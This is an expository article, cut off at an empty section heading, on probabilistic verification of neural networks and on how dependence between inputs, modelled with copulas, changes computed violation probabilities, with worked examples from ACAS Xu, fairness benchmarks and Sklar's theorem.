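# Copulas for modelling dependent inputs in the probabilistic verification of neural networks

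## What probabilistic verification of a network computes

Probabilistic verification of a neural network means computing the probability that the network's output violates a stated property when its inputs vary at random, or proving upper and lower bounds on that probability. In a typical case, an engineer wants to know how often sensor noise will change the advice of an aircraft collision-avoidance controller from safe to unsafe. The field grew out of formal verification, which proves facts about programs instead of testing them on examples. The probability of a violation depends on how the inputs vary together as well as on how each one varies alone.

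### The network, the property and the question

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a vector $x$, multiplies it by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a vector $b$, and applies an activation function $\sigma$ to every coordinate, which gives $\sigma(Wx + b)$. A common activation is the ReLU, $\max(0, x)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. After training, each layer's $W$ and $b$ are fixed, so the network is a deterministic function $f$ and any randomness in its output comes from the input.

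The properties are usually linear inequalities on the network's output $y = f(x)$, written $Hy \le w$. For example, the networks of ACAS Xu, a standard benchmark from aircraft collision avoidance, produce one score for each of five advisories, and a property may compare one score with the other four. For a random input $X$, the violation probability is the probability that $f(X)$ violates at least one of the inequalities.

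Worst-case verification, the older and more developed problem, involves no probabilities. The analyst fixes a set of inputs, usually a box, and tries to prove that every point in it satisfies the property. The result is a proof, a counterexample or, if the method is too coarse, no verdict. Goubault and Putot (2024), in *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks*, use a network small enough to check by hand. It has inputs $x_1$ in [−2, 2] and $x_2$ in [−1, 1], two hidden neurons and two outputs:

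$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2), \quad y_1 = h_1 - h_2, \quad y_2 = h_1 + h_2.$$

The output counts as unsafe when $y_1 \le -2$ and $y_2 \ge 2$. Whenever $x_1$ is larger than $|x_2|$, both hidden neurons are positive and the outputs are $y_1 = -2x_2$ and $y_2 = 2x_1$. The output is therefore unsafe at $x_2 = 1$ with $x_1$ anywhere from 1 to 2, and a worst-case verifier must report a violation. But those inputs lie on one edge of the input rectangle. If $x_2$ is uniform on [−1, 1], it equals exactly 1 with probability zero, so the violation probability is also zero.

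The two problems also differ when noise is unbounded. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* that Gaussian disturbances have no largest value, so methods that compute the range of outputs over a bounded set have difficulty handling them. The probabilistic question still makes sense because very large disturbances are very rare.

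### Marginal and joint distributions

The cumulative distribution function of a single random quantity $X$ is $F(x) = P(X \le x)$, the probability that $X$ comes out no larger than $x$. For several inputs the corresponding function is

$$F(x_1, \dots, x_n) = P(X_1 \le x_1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } X_n \le x_n),$$

and it describes their joint distribution. The distribution of one input taken alone is its marginal. The joint distribution fixes every marginal (let all the other arguments grow without limit), but the marginals do not fix the joint distribution. Suppose each of two sensors reads too high with probability 0.1. If neither reading carries any information about the other, both are too high with probability 0.01. If the same fault causes both errors, the probability is 0.1.

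Inputs are independent when their joint distribution function is the product of the marginal ones, $F(x_1, \dots, x_n) = F_1(x_1) \cdots F_n(x_n)$. Correlation is narrower than dependence, because the usual coefficient measures only how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It can be zero even when they are strongly dependent. For example, if $X$ is uniform on [−1, 1] and $Y = X^2$, then $X$ determines $Y$, but their correlation is zero.

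### Sampled estimates and sound bounds

The easy way to estimate a violation probability is to draw many inputs, run the network on each and count the violations. If 10,000 draws produce no violation, the analyst can state with 99.9% confidence that the violation probability is below about 0.0007, because with any higher probability, fewer than one in a thousand such runs would be free of violations. This is good enough for many purposes, but it leaves a small chance that the statement is false, and it requires a fully specified joint distribution to draw from.

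A sound bound is a limit on the probability that is certain to hold for every input distribution the assumptions allow. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, compute such bounds by splitting the input space into boxes. For each box, a worst-case method tries to prove that all its points satisfy the property or that all of them violate it. If it can prove neither, the algorithm splits the box and tries again. At every stage, the violation probability is at least the total probability of the boxes proved to violate the property, and at most one minus the total probability of the boxes proved to satisfy it. The gap between these limits is exactly the probability of the undecided boxes, so the algorithm works on the most probable boxes first. Li and colleagues compute the bounds in the same way, but use sampled points near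 the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs to decide where to split. The bounds stay sound because the samples only guide the search.

Boetius and colleagues compared their bounds with an exact count and with a statistical method on three ACAS Xu networks, with uniformly distributed inputs:

| Network | Exact violation rate | Sound bounds, 10 seconds | Sound bounds, 1 hour | Upper bound at 99.9% confidence |
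|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 1.43% | 0.17% to 2.92% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 3.61% |
| N4,9 | 0.15% | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.73% |
| N5,8 | 2.20% | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 4.52% |

The exact counts took 4.5 to 12.5 hours, on different hardware, and the statistical bounds took 20 to 65 seconds. In two of the three rows, the sound upper bound was already tighter than the statistical one after ten seconds. Over all 36 cases, however, the sound method was both faster and tighter in only 13.

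Computing a guaranteed answer takes longer as the number of input variables grows. Even with uniformly distributed inputs, the exact problem is #P-complete, so it is among the hardest counting problems, such as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. On a benchmark that Boetius and colleagues built from US census data, their algorithm finished within half an hour for up to seven input variables but exceeded its one-hour limit with eight.

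A bound is sound only if every step used to compute it is sound. ProbStar, a verifier from 2023, propagates sets of inputs through the network with guarantees but then estimates the probability of each set numerically. Its final results are therefore not guaranteed, although *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) counts it among the methods with guarantees. In the comparison that Goubault and Putot published, ProbStar gives one ACAS Xu property a probability between 0.9801 and 0.9804 at its coarser setting and 0.9769 at its finest. These results cannot both be sound, because 0.9769 lies outside the first range. Floating-point errors also undermine soundness, though to a lesser extent, and Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation does not account for them.

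### Inputs that are themselves uncertain

The discussion so far assumes a known input distribution, but in practice an engineer may know that sensor noise is roughly Gaussian without knowing its mean, or may know only the range of a quantity. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the world, such as the scatter of repeated measurements. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, such as not knowing which distribution produces the scatter. A reading of the form $V + \varepsilon$, where $V$ lies in a known interval and $\varepsilon$ is random noise, contains both. Assuming a convenient distribution for $V$, such as a uniform one, gives a precise answer that the evidence does not support, and Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues warn that this can create false confidence.

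A p-box (probability box) keeps the two separate. It consists of a lower cumulative distribution function $\underline{F}$ and an upper one $\overline{F}$, and represents every distribution whose cumulative distribution function lies between them. For example, if a Gaussian has standard deviation 1 and a mean between 0 and 1, the probability of a value at or below zero ranges from about 0.16 (mean 1) to 0.5 (mean 0), so these are the values of $\underline{F}$ and $\overline{F}$ at zero. A precisely specified distribution is the special case where the two curves coincide. A bare range is also a p-box, whose upper curve jumps from 0 to 1 at the bottom of the range and whose lower curve does so at the top. A p-box also includes unintended distributions, such as non-Gaussian ones that fit between the curves, so bounds computed from it remain valid but can be wider than necessary.

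An interval Dempster-Shafer structure (DSI) is a finite version of a p-box that a computer can work with. It is a list of intervals, called focal elements, each with a probability mass, and the masses add up to 1. The mass of an interval may be distributed within it in any way. To turn a p-box into a DSI, one replaces the p-box's two curves with staircases that enclose them and takes an interval from each step.

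Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda, in *Probabilistic verification of neural networks*, a seminar talk, give an example with six focal elements. Suppose it describes one output of a network, and that any value above 0.75 is a violation:

| Focal element | Mass | Position relative to the violating values |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 0.25] | 0.1 | outside |
| [−0.5, 0.5] | 0.2 | outside |
| [0.25, 1] | 0.3 | partly inside |
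| [0.5, 1] | 0.1 | partly inside |
| [0.5, 2] | 0.1 | partly inside |
| [1, 2] | 0.2 | inside |

Only [1, 2] lies wholly above 0.75, so its mass is certain to produce violations and the lower bound is 0.2. The upper bound sums the mass of every interval that contains violating values, 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7. The violation probability is between 0.2 and 0.7, and the DSI alone cannot narrow this range because the mass of the three straddling intervals could fall on either side of 0.75. The lower bound is called the belief and the upper bound the plausibility.

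### Carrying intervals through the layers

To obtain a DSI for the output, one propagates the focal elements of the input DSIs through the network. Multiplying an interval [l, u] by a positive weight scales both ends, and a negative weight also swaps them. Adding intervals adds their lower ends together and their upper ends together. A ReLU maps [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

In the small network above, $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$ both have the range [−3, 3], and after the ReLU both hidden neurons have the range [0, 3]. The output layer then gives [−3, 3] for $y_1$ and [0, 6] for $y_2$, but the true ranges are [−2, 2] and [0, 4]. Every step was correct, so the excess comes from treating the two hidden neurons as if they could take any pair of values in their ranges. They cannot, because they share their inputs, and $h_1 = 3$ requires $x_2 = -1$ while $h_2 = 3$ requires $x_2 = 1$. Even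 before the ReLU, the possible pairs fill a tilted rectangle of area 16, and the box around it has area 36. This is called the wrapping effect, and it tends to get worse with depth.

The bounds remain loose even when the inputs are divided more finely. With both inputs uniform and independent, the probability that $y_2 \ge 2$ is exactly 1/4, because the event is equivalent to $x_1 \ge 1$. For this probability, Goubault and Putot report DSI bounds of 0.05 and 0.52 with 100 focal elements per input, and of 0.062 and 0.502 with 1,000.

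The usual remedy is to replace boxes with zonotopes, which are affine images of a cube. Each neuron's value is written as a centre plus a weighted sum of variables that range over [−1, 1] and are shared between neurons. Because of this sharing, affine layers are computed exactly, and only a ReLU whose input may have either sign requires an approximation. Assuming independent inputs, and using zonotopes as focal elements with 1,000 slices per input, Goubault and Putot bound the probability of the same event between 0.25 and 0.251.

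That assumption affects the result through the masses. Suppose $x_1$ has the focal elements [−2, 0] and [0, 2] and $x_2$ has the focal elements [−1, 0] and [0, 1], each with mass 0.5. Choosing one element for each input yields four boxes, or cells, over which the difference $x_1 - x_2$ has the ranges [−2, 1], [−3, 0], [0, 3] and [−1, 2]. These ranges are the same however the inputs depend on each other, but the masses of the cells change with the dependence. If the inputs are independent, each cell has mass 0.25. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ always have the same sign, the first and last cells have mass 0.5 each and the other two have mass 0. The marginals and the network are the same in both cases, so the joint distribution has to come from data, knowledge of the physical system or an assumption.

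## How assuming independent inputs changes the answer

If an analyst treats dependent inputs as independent, the computed violation probability can be too high or too low, sometimes by a factor of more than ten. The direction and size of the error depend on the network, the property and the inputs. The effect is clearest when the inputs are normally distributed and the output is a linear function of them, because each probability then has a formula.

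### Two correlated inputs

Suppose that a network's output is the sum of its two inputs, $x_1 + x_2$, and that an output of 4 or more violates the property. This is less artificial than it looks, since a ReLU network is exactly linear within each of the regions into which its neurons divide the input space. Each input is standard normal (Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and their correlation is $r$. The inputs are also jointly normal, which means that every weighted sum of them is normal. The output therefore has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance

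$$\mathrm{Var}(x_1 + x_2) = 1 + 1 + 2r = 2(1 + r).$$

With $\Phi$ for the standard normal cumulative distribution function, the violation probability is

$$P(x_1 + x_2 \ge 4) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{4}{\sqrt{2(1+r)}}\right).$$

If the output is the difference $x_1 - x_2$ instead, the variance is $2(1 - r)$ and the same calculation applies.

| Correlation $r$ | $P(x_1 + x_2 \ge 4)$ | $P(x_1 - x_2 \ge 4)$ |
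|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | below $10^{-18}$ | 0.020 |
| −0.5 | 0.00003 | 0.0105 |
| 0 | 0.0023 | 0.0023 |
| 0.5 | 0.0105 | 0.00003 |
| 0.9 | 0.020 | below $10^{-18}$ |

An analyst who assumes independence gets 0.0023 in every row. For the sum, the true probability is 4.5 times that figure if the correlation is 0.5, and about one seventieth of it if the correlation is −0.5. The marginals are the same in each case, so the analyst cannot detect the error from data on each input alone. Perfect correlation raises the probability to 0.023, and some dependence that is not jointly normal raises it further, to about 0.046.

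The relative error also grows as the violation becomes rarer. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 multiplies the violation probability by 1.6 if the threshold is 2, by 4.5 if it is 4, and by 24 if it is 6. Safety properties usually concern rare violations, so assuming independence is riskier there than in everyday statistics.

### Which way the error goes

For an output $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, the variance is $w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2 r w_1 w_2$, so correlation widens the output distribution when $r w_1 w_2$ is positive and narrows it when $r w_1 w_2$ is negative. Positive correlation therefore widens it if the weights have the same sign. A wider distribution makes a rare violation more likely, but it makes a violation less likely if the violation's probability is above one half. For example, the probability that $x_1 + x_2$ is at least −1 falls from 0.76 to 0.72 as the correlation rises from 0 to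 0.5.

An engineer who knows that two sensors tend to err in the same direction may therefore still not know whether assuming independence is cautious. That also depends on the network's weights, and a ReLU network has different effective weights in different regions of its input space. The assumption could overstate the probability of violations in one region and understate it in another.

When the output is nonlinear, the signs of the weights do not determine whether assuming independence overstates or understates the risk. For example, consider one network that computes the maximum of two standard normal inputs and another that computes their minimum, both of which ReLU layers can do exactly. An output of 2 or more is a violation, which occurs for the maximum if either input reaches 2 and for the minimum only if both do. The probability of a violation with independent inputs is 0.045 for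 the maximum and 0.0005 for the minimum, but with perfectly correlated inputs it is 0.023 for both. If the inputs are perfectly correlated, assuming independence therefore overstates the risk by a factor of two for the maximum and understates it by a factor of 44 for the minimum, even though neither output ever decreases when an input rises.

### Weak correlation between many inputs

With only two inputs, a correlation of 0.1 has an almost negligible effect. If the threshold for their sum is three standard deviations above the mean, with the standard deviation calculated assuming independence, the violation probability is 0.0014 for independent inputs and 0.0021 for a correlation of 0.1.

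With 25 standard normal inputs, the same correlation has a much larger effect. The output is again the sum of the inputs, and the threshold is 15. If the inputs are independent, the sum has a variance of 25 and a standard deviation of 5, so the threshold is again three standard deviations above the mean and the violation probability is 0.0014. If every pair of inputs instead has correlation 0.1, each of the 300 pairs adds 0.2 to the variance, which becomes 85. The standard deviation is then 9.2, so the threshold is only 1.63 standard deviations above the mean and the violation probability is about 0.052, which is 38 times the value under independence.

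A shared disturbance produces this pattern. Suppose that 10% of each sensor's error variance comes from a common source, such as temperature, and the other 90% is specific to that sensor. When the network adds up the readings, the individual errors partly cancel and contribute 22.5 to the variance of the sum, while the common error does not cancel and contributes 62.5.

For general weights and a common correlation $r$, the variance of the output is

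$$(1 - r)\sum_i w_i^2 + r\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)^2.$$

The second term grows with the square of the sum of the weights, so many small correlations matter when most of the weights have the same sign. If 13 of the 25 weights are +1 and 12 are −1, the common error almost cancels out and the violation probability falls to 0.0008, below its value under independence.

Such a correlation is also hard to detect. The standard error of an estimated correlation near zero is about $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ observations. With 100 observations, a true correlation of 0.1 is therefore one standard error from zero. An analyst who tests one pair of inputs at a time could easily find no significant dependence in any pair and conclude that the inputs are independent.

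### When dependence makes no difference

If one input alone determines whether a violation occurs, the probability of a violation depends only on that input's marginal. For example, the probability that $x_1 \ge 3$ is 0.0014 however $x_1$ and $x_2$ are related. This can happen even when the network uses every input. In the small network of the previous section, $x_1$ alone determines whether $y_2 \ge 2$.

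The input has to determine the event completely, though. If the output is $x_1 + 0.1 x_2$ and the threshold is 3, the second input has a tenth of the weight of the first, but a correlation of 0.9 roughly doubles the violation probability, from 0.0014 to 0.0030.

Dependence between the inputs also leaves the mean of a linear output unchanged, so an engineer who checks only the average output will not notice a wrong assumption about dependence.

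### What existing verifiers accept

Many published experiments on probabilistic verification use independent inputs, but the methods do not necessarily require them. A verifier tested only on independent noise may handle correlated noise just as well. A method requires independence only if it relies on a formula that is false for dependent inputs.

Characteristic functions are a case where independence is part of the formula. Pilipovsky, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions*, represent each distribution by its Fourier transform, $\varphi_X(t) = E[e^{itX}]$, which determines the distribution completely. They derive how an affine layer and a ReLU change this function, and convert the result back into a cumulative distribution function at the output. The method works even for Cauchy distributions, whose tails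 are so heavy that they have no mean or variance, and the authors' first example has two Cauchy inputs. To obtain the distribution of a weighted output $c^\mathsf{T} x$, they multiply the functions of its components:

$$\varphi_{c^\mathsf{T} x}(t) = \prod_j \varphi_{x_j}(c_j t).$$

This holds for independent components but not in general. The method is claimed to give guarantees for any input distribution, but *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) describes it as assuming that the neurons within each layer are independent.

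Neurons in the same layer can be dependent even when the network's inputs are independent, because they share those inputs. Take a single standard normal input $x$, two hidden neurons $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$, and their sum as the output. The output is $|x|$, which is at least 2 with probability 0.046. Treating the neurons as independent gives 0.095, because it allows both to be positive at once, which never happens. In one trial with ten hidden neurons, Pilipovsky and colleagues report a result that differs from the sampling result by 0.049, and call this very close. If the figure is a difference in probability, it is about ten times the largest standard error that 10,000 draws can have, so sampling noise alone does not explain it. Dependence between neurons is a plausible cause, as is numerical error in the transforms.

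The branch-and-bound method of Boetius and colleagues has a much weaker requirement, which is a closed-form probability for each box. Independent inputs meet it because the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities for each input. Mixtures of such distributions and Bayesian networks also meet it. A Bayesian network builds a joint distribution by giving the distribution of each variable conditional on a few others, for example working hours conditional on age. Correlated normal inputs have no closed-form box probability, and Boetius and colleagues originally listed them as a case where exact computation was not feasible. Their revised paper, *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024), removes this restriction by adding a linear layer in front of the network $f$. If the covariance matrix is $\Sigma = AA^\mathsf{T}$ and $u$ is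 a vector of independent standard normal variables, then $Au + \mu$ has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The method can therefore verify $f(Au + \mu)$ as a network with independent inputs $u$.

In the two-input example, this means setting

$$x_1 = u_1, \qquad x_2 = r u_1 + \sqrt{1 - r^2}\, u_2.$$

For $r = 0.5$, the sum becomes $1.5u_1 + 0.87u_2$, whose variance is still 3. The correlation is now part of the weights. However, a box of allowed values for $x$ becomes a slanted region in terms of $u$. The revised paper handles this by treating the restriction to that region as a condition. It bounds the probability that the property and the restriction both hold, bounds the probability of the restriction, and divides the first by the second.

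Li and colleagues use a similar change of coordinates for their probabilistic hulls. They allow any Gaussian input whose covariance matrix has full rank, which excludes only cases where some input is an exact linear function of the others. They align their boxes with the axes of the distribution, along which the components are independent, and then present the method for a diagonal covariance matrix (one without correlations) to keep the notation simple.

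Wang and Tsiotras's method, BaB-prob, splits the problem by the signs of the ReLU inputs. Within each part, the network has linear upper and lower bounds, so the calculation reduces to the probability that $x$ satisfies a set of linear inequalities. This is manageable for a Gaussian input, correlated or not, because any linear transformation of it is also Gaussian. For other distributions, Wang and Tsiotras propose integrating the density or sampling. Even in their Gaussian experiments, they estimated each probability from 100,000 samples to save time, so the reported verdicts hold with a statistical confidence, usually above 99.99%, and are not strictly sound.

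Two methods from 2019 also reduce the problem to simpler sets or functions. Wang and Tsiotras describe PROVEN as computing linear bounds on the network's output and then using them to bound the probability. The linear bounds hold whatever the dependence between inputs, but the probability bound may not. Pilipovsky and colleagues note that PROVEN uses concentration inequalities, which limit how far a sum is likely to stray from its mean. Standard ones such as Hoeffding's assume independent terms. The semidefinite method of Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas computes an ellipsoid that contains the output with a given probability. A confidence ellipsoid for the input is defined by the mean and covariance, so this method can account for correlation. However, it is slow, and its bounds are so loose that it confirmed none of the 49 true properties on Wang and Tsiotras's toy networks.

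| Method | Dependence between inputs | Inputs in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristic functions | multiplies components as if independent | Cauchy, in Pilipovsky and colleagues' first example |
| Branch and bound (Boetius and colleagues) | Bayesian networks, mixtures, correlated normals | independent, uniform and Bayesian-network inputs |
| Probabilistic hulls (Li and colleagues) | Gaussian with full-rank covariance | Gaussian |
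| BaB-prob | general in principle, easiest for Gaussian | Gaussian without correlation |
| PROVEN | depends on the probability inequality | Gaussian without correlation, in Wang and Tsiotras's tests |
| Semidefinite method | covariance | Gaussian without correlation, in Wang and Tsiotras's tests |

ProbStar is not in the table because its published comparisons cover its speed and accuracy more than the dependence it allows. Li and colleagues ran it on Gaussian inputs for ACAS Xu and a rocket-landing controller.

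### What the benchmarks leave out

The violation rates for ACAS Xu in the previous section came from uniformly distributed inputs. Inputs distributed uniformly on a box are independent, because their constant joint density is the product of constant marginal densities. The 1.43% rate for one network is therefore the share of the input box that leads to a violation. It does not estimate how often violations occur in flight, where the distance, angles and speeds of two aircraft depend on each other.

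The rocket-landing controller has nine inputs: the rocket's position, velocity, angle and angular velocity, and the three previous control actions. The controller chose those actions when the rocket was in almost the same state, so the inputs are far from independent across real landings. Independence is a more reasonable assumption if the input distribution describes only measurement error around one fixed state. Even then, position and velocity estimates often come from the same filter, which makes their errors correlated.

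Ignoring dependence probably matters most for images, because BaB-prob's main advantage is with high-dimensional inputs. Wang and Tsiotras used it on a network with six hidden layers of 256 neurons that classifies handwritten digits, and verified all the test problems within two minutes each. The method of Boetius and colleagues verified 23% of them. Each image has 784 pixels, and the noise on each pixel was independent, whereas a change in lighting affects all the pixels together. If a violation is three standard deviations from the mean under independence and all the weights are equal, a correlation of 0.01 between pixels raises its probability from 0.0014 to 0.16. Equal weights are an extreme case, and weights of mixed sign would cancel much of the effect, but tests with independent noise cannot measure how much.

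Rerunning these benchmarks with a full covariance matrix would be a useful test, and several of the methods already allow it for Gaussian inputs, but it would not cover every kind of dependence. Let $x_1$ be standard normal, and let $x_2$ equal $x_1$ or $-x_1$ with equal probability, independently of $x_1$. Both inputs are standard normal and their correlation is zero. But their sum is $2x_1$ half of the time and 0 otherwise, so it reaches 4 with probability 0.011, five times the value under independence. A verifier that takes the covariance matrix and assumes joint normality would return 0.0023. Cantelli's inequality, which uses only the mean and variance of the sum, still holds, but it guarantees only that the probability is at most 0.11.

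### Fairness, where dependence is the question

In most of these examples, dependence changes a number. In fairness verification, assuming independence can make the problem disappear. Demographic parity compares how often a network makes a favourable decision, such as approving a loan, for two groups. A common version, which Boetius and colleagues use, requires

$$\frac{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{disadvantaged group})}{P(\text{yes} \mid \text{advantaged group})} \ge \gamma,$$

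often with $\gamma = 0.8$. Suppose that the network does not receive the group as an input. If the analyst also assumes that the other inputs are independent of the group, both probabilities are equal and the ratio is exactly 1. Every such network passes, whatever its weights.

The true ratio can be far lower, because other features carry information about the group. Suppose the network approves anyone whose credit score is at least 0. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but the mean is 0 in the advantaged group and −0.5 in the disadvantaged group. The approval rates are then 50% and 31%, so the ratio is 0.62, which fails the test. If the groups are the same size, the correlation between group and score is only 0.24. Assuming independence would give a ratio of 1, even with the correct marginal distribution of scores.

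Fairness benchmarks have included dependent inputs for longer than most other benchmarks. FairSquare, a verifier from 2017, came with a benchmark based on census data. It tests three small networks against two fairness criteria under three input distributions, one with independent inputs and two given by Bayesian networks. Boetius and colleagues repeated the benchmark with their revised method and solved four more problems than FairSquare within 15 minutes. On the problems that both tools solved, their median time was 4 seconds and FairSquare's was 44 seconds.

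The paper's own census benchmark uses a single Bayesian network fitted to eight variables, including sex, age, education and weekly working hours. Smaller versions of the benchmark use the same distribution and average over the variables they leave out, which preserves the dependence among the rest. All the variables are discrete, so every combination of values could in principle be checked, but four variables already have 38,000 combinations and eight have 2.4 billion. Enumeration was faster with up to three variables, and branch and bound was faster beyond that. The experiment measures run time and does not isolate the effect of dependence on the verdict, but it shows that a sound method can work with a fitted joint distribution, at least for a few discrete variables.

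## Separating marginals from dependence with a copula

A copula is a joint cumulative distribution function whose marginals are all uniform on [0, 1]. It describes how the inputs vary together and contains no information about the distribution of any single input. An analyst can therefore change the dependence between a network's inputs while keeping their marginals fixed.

### Replacing each input by its quantile level

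The quantile level of a value $x$ is $F(x)$, the value of the input's cumulative distribution function at $x$. For a standard normal input, 1.28 has quantile level 0.90 and 2.33 has quantile level 0.99. To find the copula of two inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$, one replaces each by its own quantile level, $U_1 = F_1(X_1)$ and $U_2 = F_2(X_2)$. If the marginals are continuous, both levels are uniform on [0, 1], since an input falls below its own 90th percentile 90% of the time whatever its distribution. For a strictly increasing $F$, the calculation is

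$$P(F(X) \le u) = P(X \le F^{-1}(u)) = F(F^{-1}(u)) = u.$$

The copula is the joint distribution function of these levels, $C(u_1, u_2) = P(U_1 \le u_1 \text{ and } U_2 \le u_2)$.

An increasing change of scale does not change the copula. If an engineer takes the logarithm of a distance, or standardises every input before passing it to the network, each reading keeps its quantile level, so a reading in the top 1% stays in the top 1%. Geenens (2019), in *An essay on copula modelling for discrete random vectors*, calls copulas "margin-free" for this reason. Correlation depends on the marginals as well as the copula. If $Z$ is standard normal, $Z$ and $2Z$ have correlation 1, but $e^Z$ and $e^{2Z}$ have correlation 0.67, even though both pairs have the same copula. A decreasing change of scale, such as reversing the sign of an angle, can change the copula because it turns the level $u$ into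 $1 - u$.

### Sklar's theorem

The mathematician Abe Sklar published the central result about copulas in 1959. For every joint distribution function $F$ with marginals $F_1, \dots, F_n$, there is a copula $C$ such that

$$F(x_1, \dots, x_n) = C(F_1(x_1), \dots, F_n(x_n)).$$

If all the marginals are continuous, only one copula satisfies this equation. Conversely, inserting any marginals into any copula gives a joint distribution with those marginals.

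For continuous marginals, the proof uses the quantile levels. The events $X_1 \le x_1$ and $U_1 \le F_1(x_1)$ are the same, apart from cases of probability zero, so the joint distribution of the inputs is the joint distribution of the levels evaluated at $F_1(x_1), \dots, F_n(x_n)$. The converse makes copulas useful for building models. An engineer can give one sensor Gaussian noise and another uniform noise, take each marginal from a different source, and choose the dependence separately.

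A discrete input has a distribution function that jumps, so its quantile levels skip part of [0, 1] and cannot be uniform. A copula still exists, and *An analysis of the Rüschendorf transform* (2013) proves this in general by filling each jump with a randomly drawn level. Different ways of filling the jumps give different copulas. Geenens (2023), in *(Re-)reading Sklar (1959)*, points out that Sklar's French original contains no single theorem in the modern form. Its first theorem concerns a function defined only at the levels the marginals reach, which later authors named the subcopula. The subcopula is always unique. For continuous marginals it is the copula itself, but for discrete ones it can usually be extended to a copula in more than one way.

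### Independence and the two extremes

Three copulas serve as reference points for all the others:

$$\Pi(u, v) = uv, \qquad M(u, v) = \min(u, v), \qquad W(u, v) = \max(u + v - 1, 0).$$

$\Pi$ is the independence copula. $M$ is the comonotone copula, for which the inputs always have the same quantile level, $U_1 = U_2$. $W$ is the countermonotone copula, for which $U_1 = 1 - U_2$, so one input is at its highest when the other is at its lowest. *Dependence properties of bivariate copula families* (Ansari and Rockel, 2023) notes that every copula of two inputs lies between $W$ and $M$ at every point. This is the starting point for bounds when the dependence is unknown. With three or more inputs, the corresponding lower limit is no longer a copula, because three inputs cannot all be perfectly opposed to one another.

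Mixtures of these copulas are also copulas. In the earlier example where $x_2$ equals $x_1$ or $-x_1$ with equal probability, the copula is $\tfrac12 M + \tfrac12 W$, which is far from $\Pi$ even though the correlation is zero.

### The volume of a box

A copula gives the probability of a corner region, $U_1 \le u$ and $U_2 \le v$. Verification usually needs the probability of a box, with $U_1$ between $a_1$ and $b_1$ and $U_2$ between $a_2$ and $b_2$. This is the copula volume of the box:

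$$V_C = C(b_1, b_2) - C(a_1, b_2) - C(b_1, a_2) + C(a_1, a_2).$$

The first term covers the whole region below and to the left of the box's top right corner. The next two remove the parts to the left of the box and below it, and the last restores the region that both of them removed. For $U_1$ between 0.5 and 0.8 and $U_2$ between 0.6 and 0.9, the values are:

| Copula | $C(0.8, 0.9)$ | $C(0.5, 0.9)$ | $C(0.8, 0.6)$ | $C(0.5, 0.6)$ | Volume |
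|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countermonotone | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Independence | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Comonotone | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Under independence, the volume is the area of the box, 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Under comonotone dependence, both levels must lie between 0.6 and 0.8, which has probability 0.2. Under countermonotone dependence, the levels always add up to 1, but every point in this box has a larger sum, so the volume is 0. A copula gives every box a volume of at least zero.

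### Families of copulas

Analysts usually pick a family of copulas with one or two parameters. The Gaussian copula is the copula of jointly normal inputs with correlation $\rho$. With normal marginals it gives a joint normal distribution, but it can also join uniform or heavy-tailed marginals.

The t copula comes from dividing correlated normal inputs by a shared random factor. When the factor is small, both inputs become extreme at once. Sensors behave like this if vibration occasionally amplifies all their errors together. As the degrees of freedom, $\nu$, increase, the factor varies less and the t copula approaches the Gaussian copula.

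The Clayton and Gumbel copulas are Archimedean, which means that they have the form $C(u, v) = \psi(\psi^{-1}(u) + \psi^{-1}(v))$ for a decreasing function $\psi$. Taking $\psi(t) = (1 + t)^{-1/\theta}$ gives the Clayton copula, and $\psi(t) = \exp(-t^{1/\theta})$ gives the Gumbel copula:

$$C_{\text{Clayton}} = \left(u^{-\theta} + v^{-\theta} - 1\right)^{-1/\theta}, \qquad C_{\text{Gumbel}} = \exp\!\left(-\left[(-\ln u)^\theta + (-\ln v)^\theta\right]^{1/\theta}\right).$$

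Comparing copula families requires a measure of dependence that does not change with the marginals. Kendall's tau is suitable because it depends only on the copula when the marginals are continuous. Two independent observations of a pair of inputs are concordant if the observation with the larger first input also has the larger second input, and discordant if it has the smaller second input. Tau is the probability of concordance minus the probability of discordance, so $\tau = 0.5$ means that two observations are concordant with probability 0.75. Tau equals $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$ for the Gaussian and t copulas, $\theta/(\theta + 2)$ for Clayton and $1 - 1/\theta$ for Gumbel.

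Tau averages over the whole distribution, but rare violations often depend on one corner of it. Upper tail dependence is the limit, as $q$ approaches 1, of the probability that one input exceeds its quantile at level $q$ given that the other does:

$$\lambda_U = \lim_{q \to 1} P(U_2 > q \mid U_1 > q) = \lim_{q \to 1} \frac{1 - 2q + C(q, q)}{1 - q}.$$

Lower tail dependence, $\lambda_L$, is the same limit for values below a quantile as $q$ approaches 0. The Gaussian copula has neither upper nor lower tail dependence unless the inputs are perfectly correlated. The t copula has both, and with four degrees of freedom each coefficient is 0.08 even when $\rho = 0$.

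### The same tau with different tails

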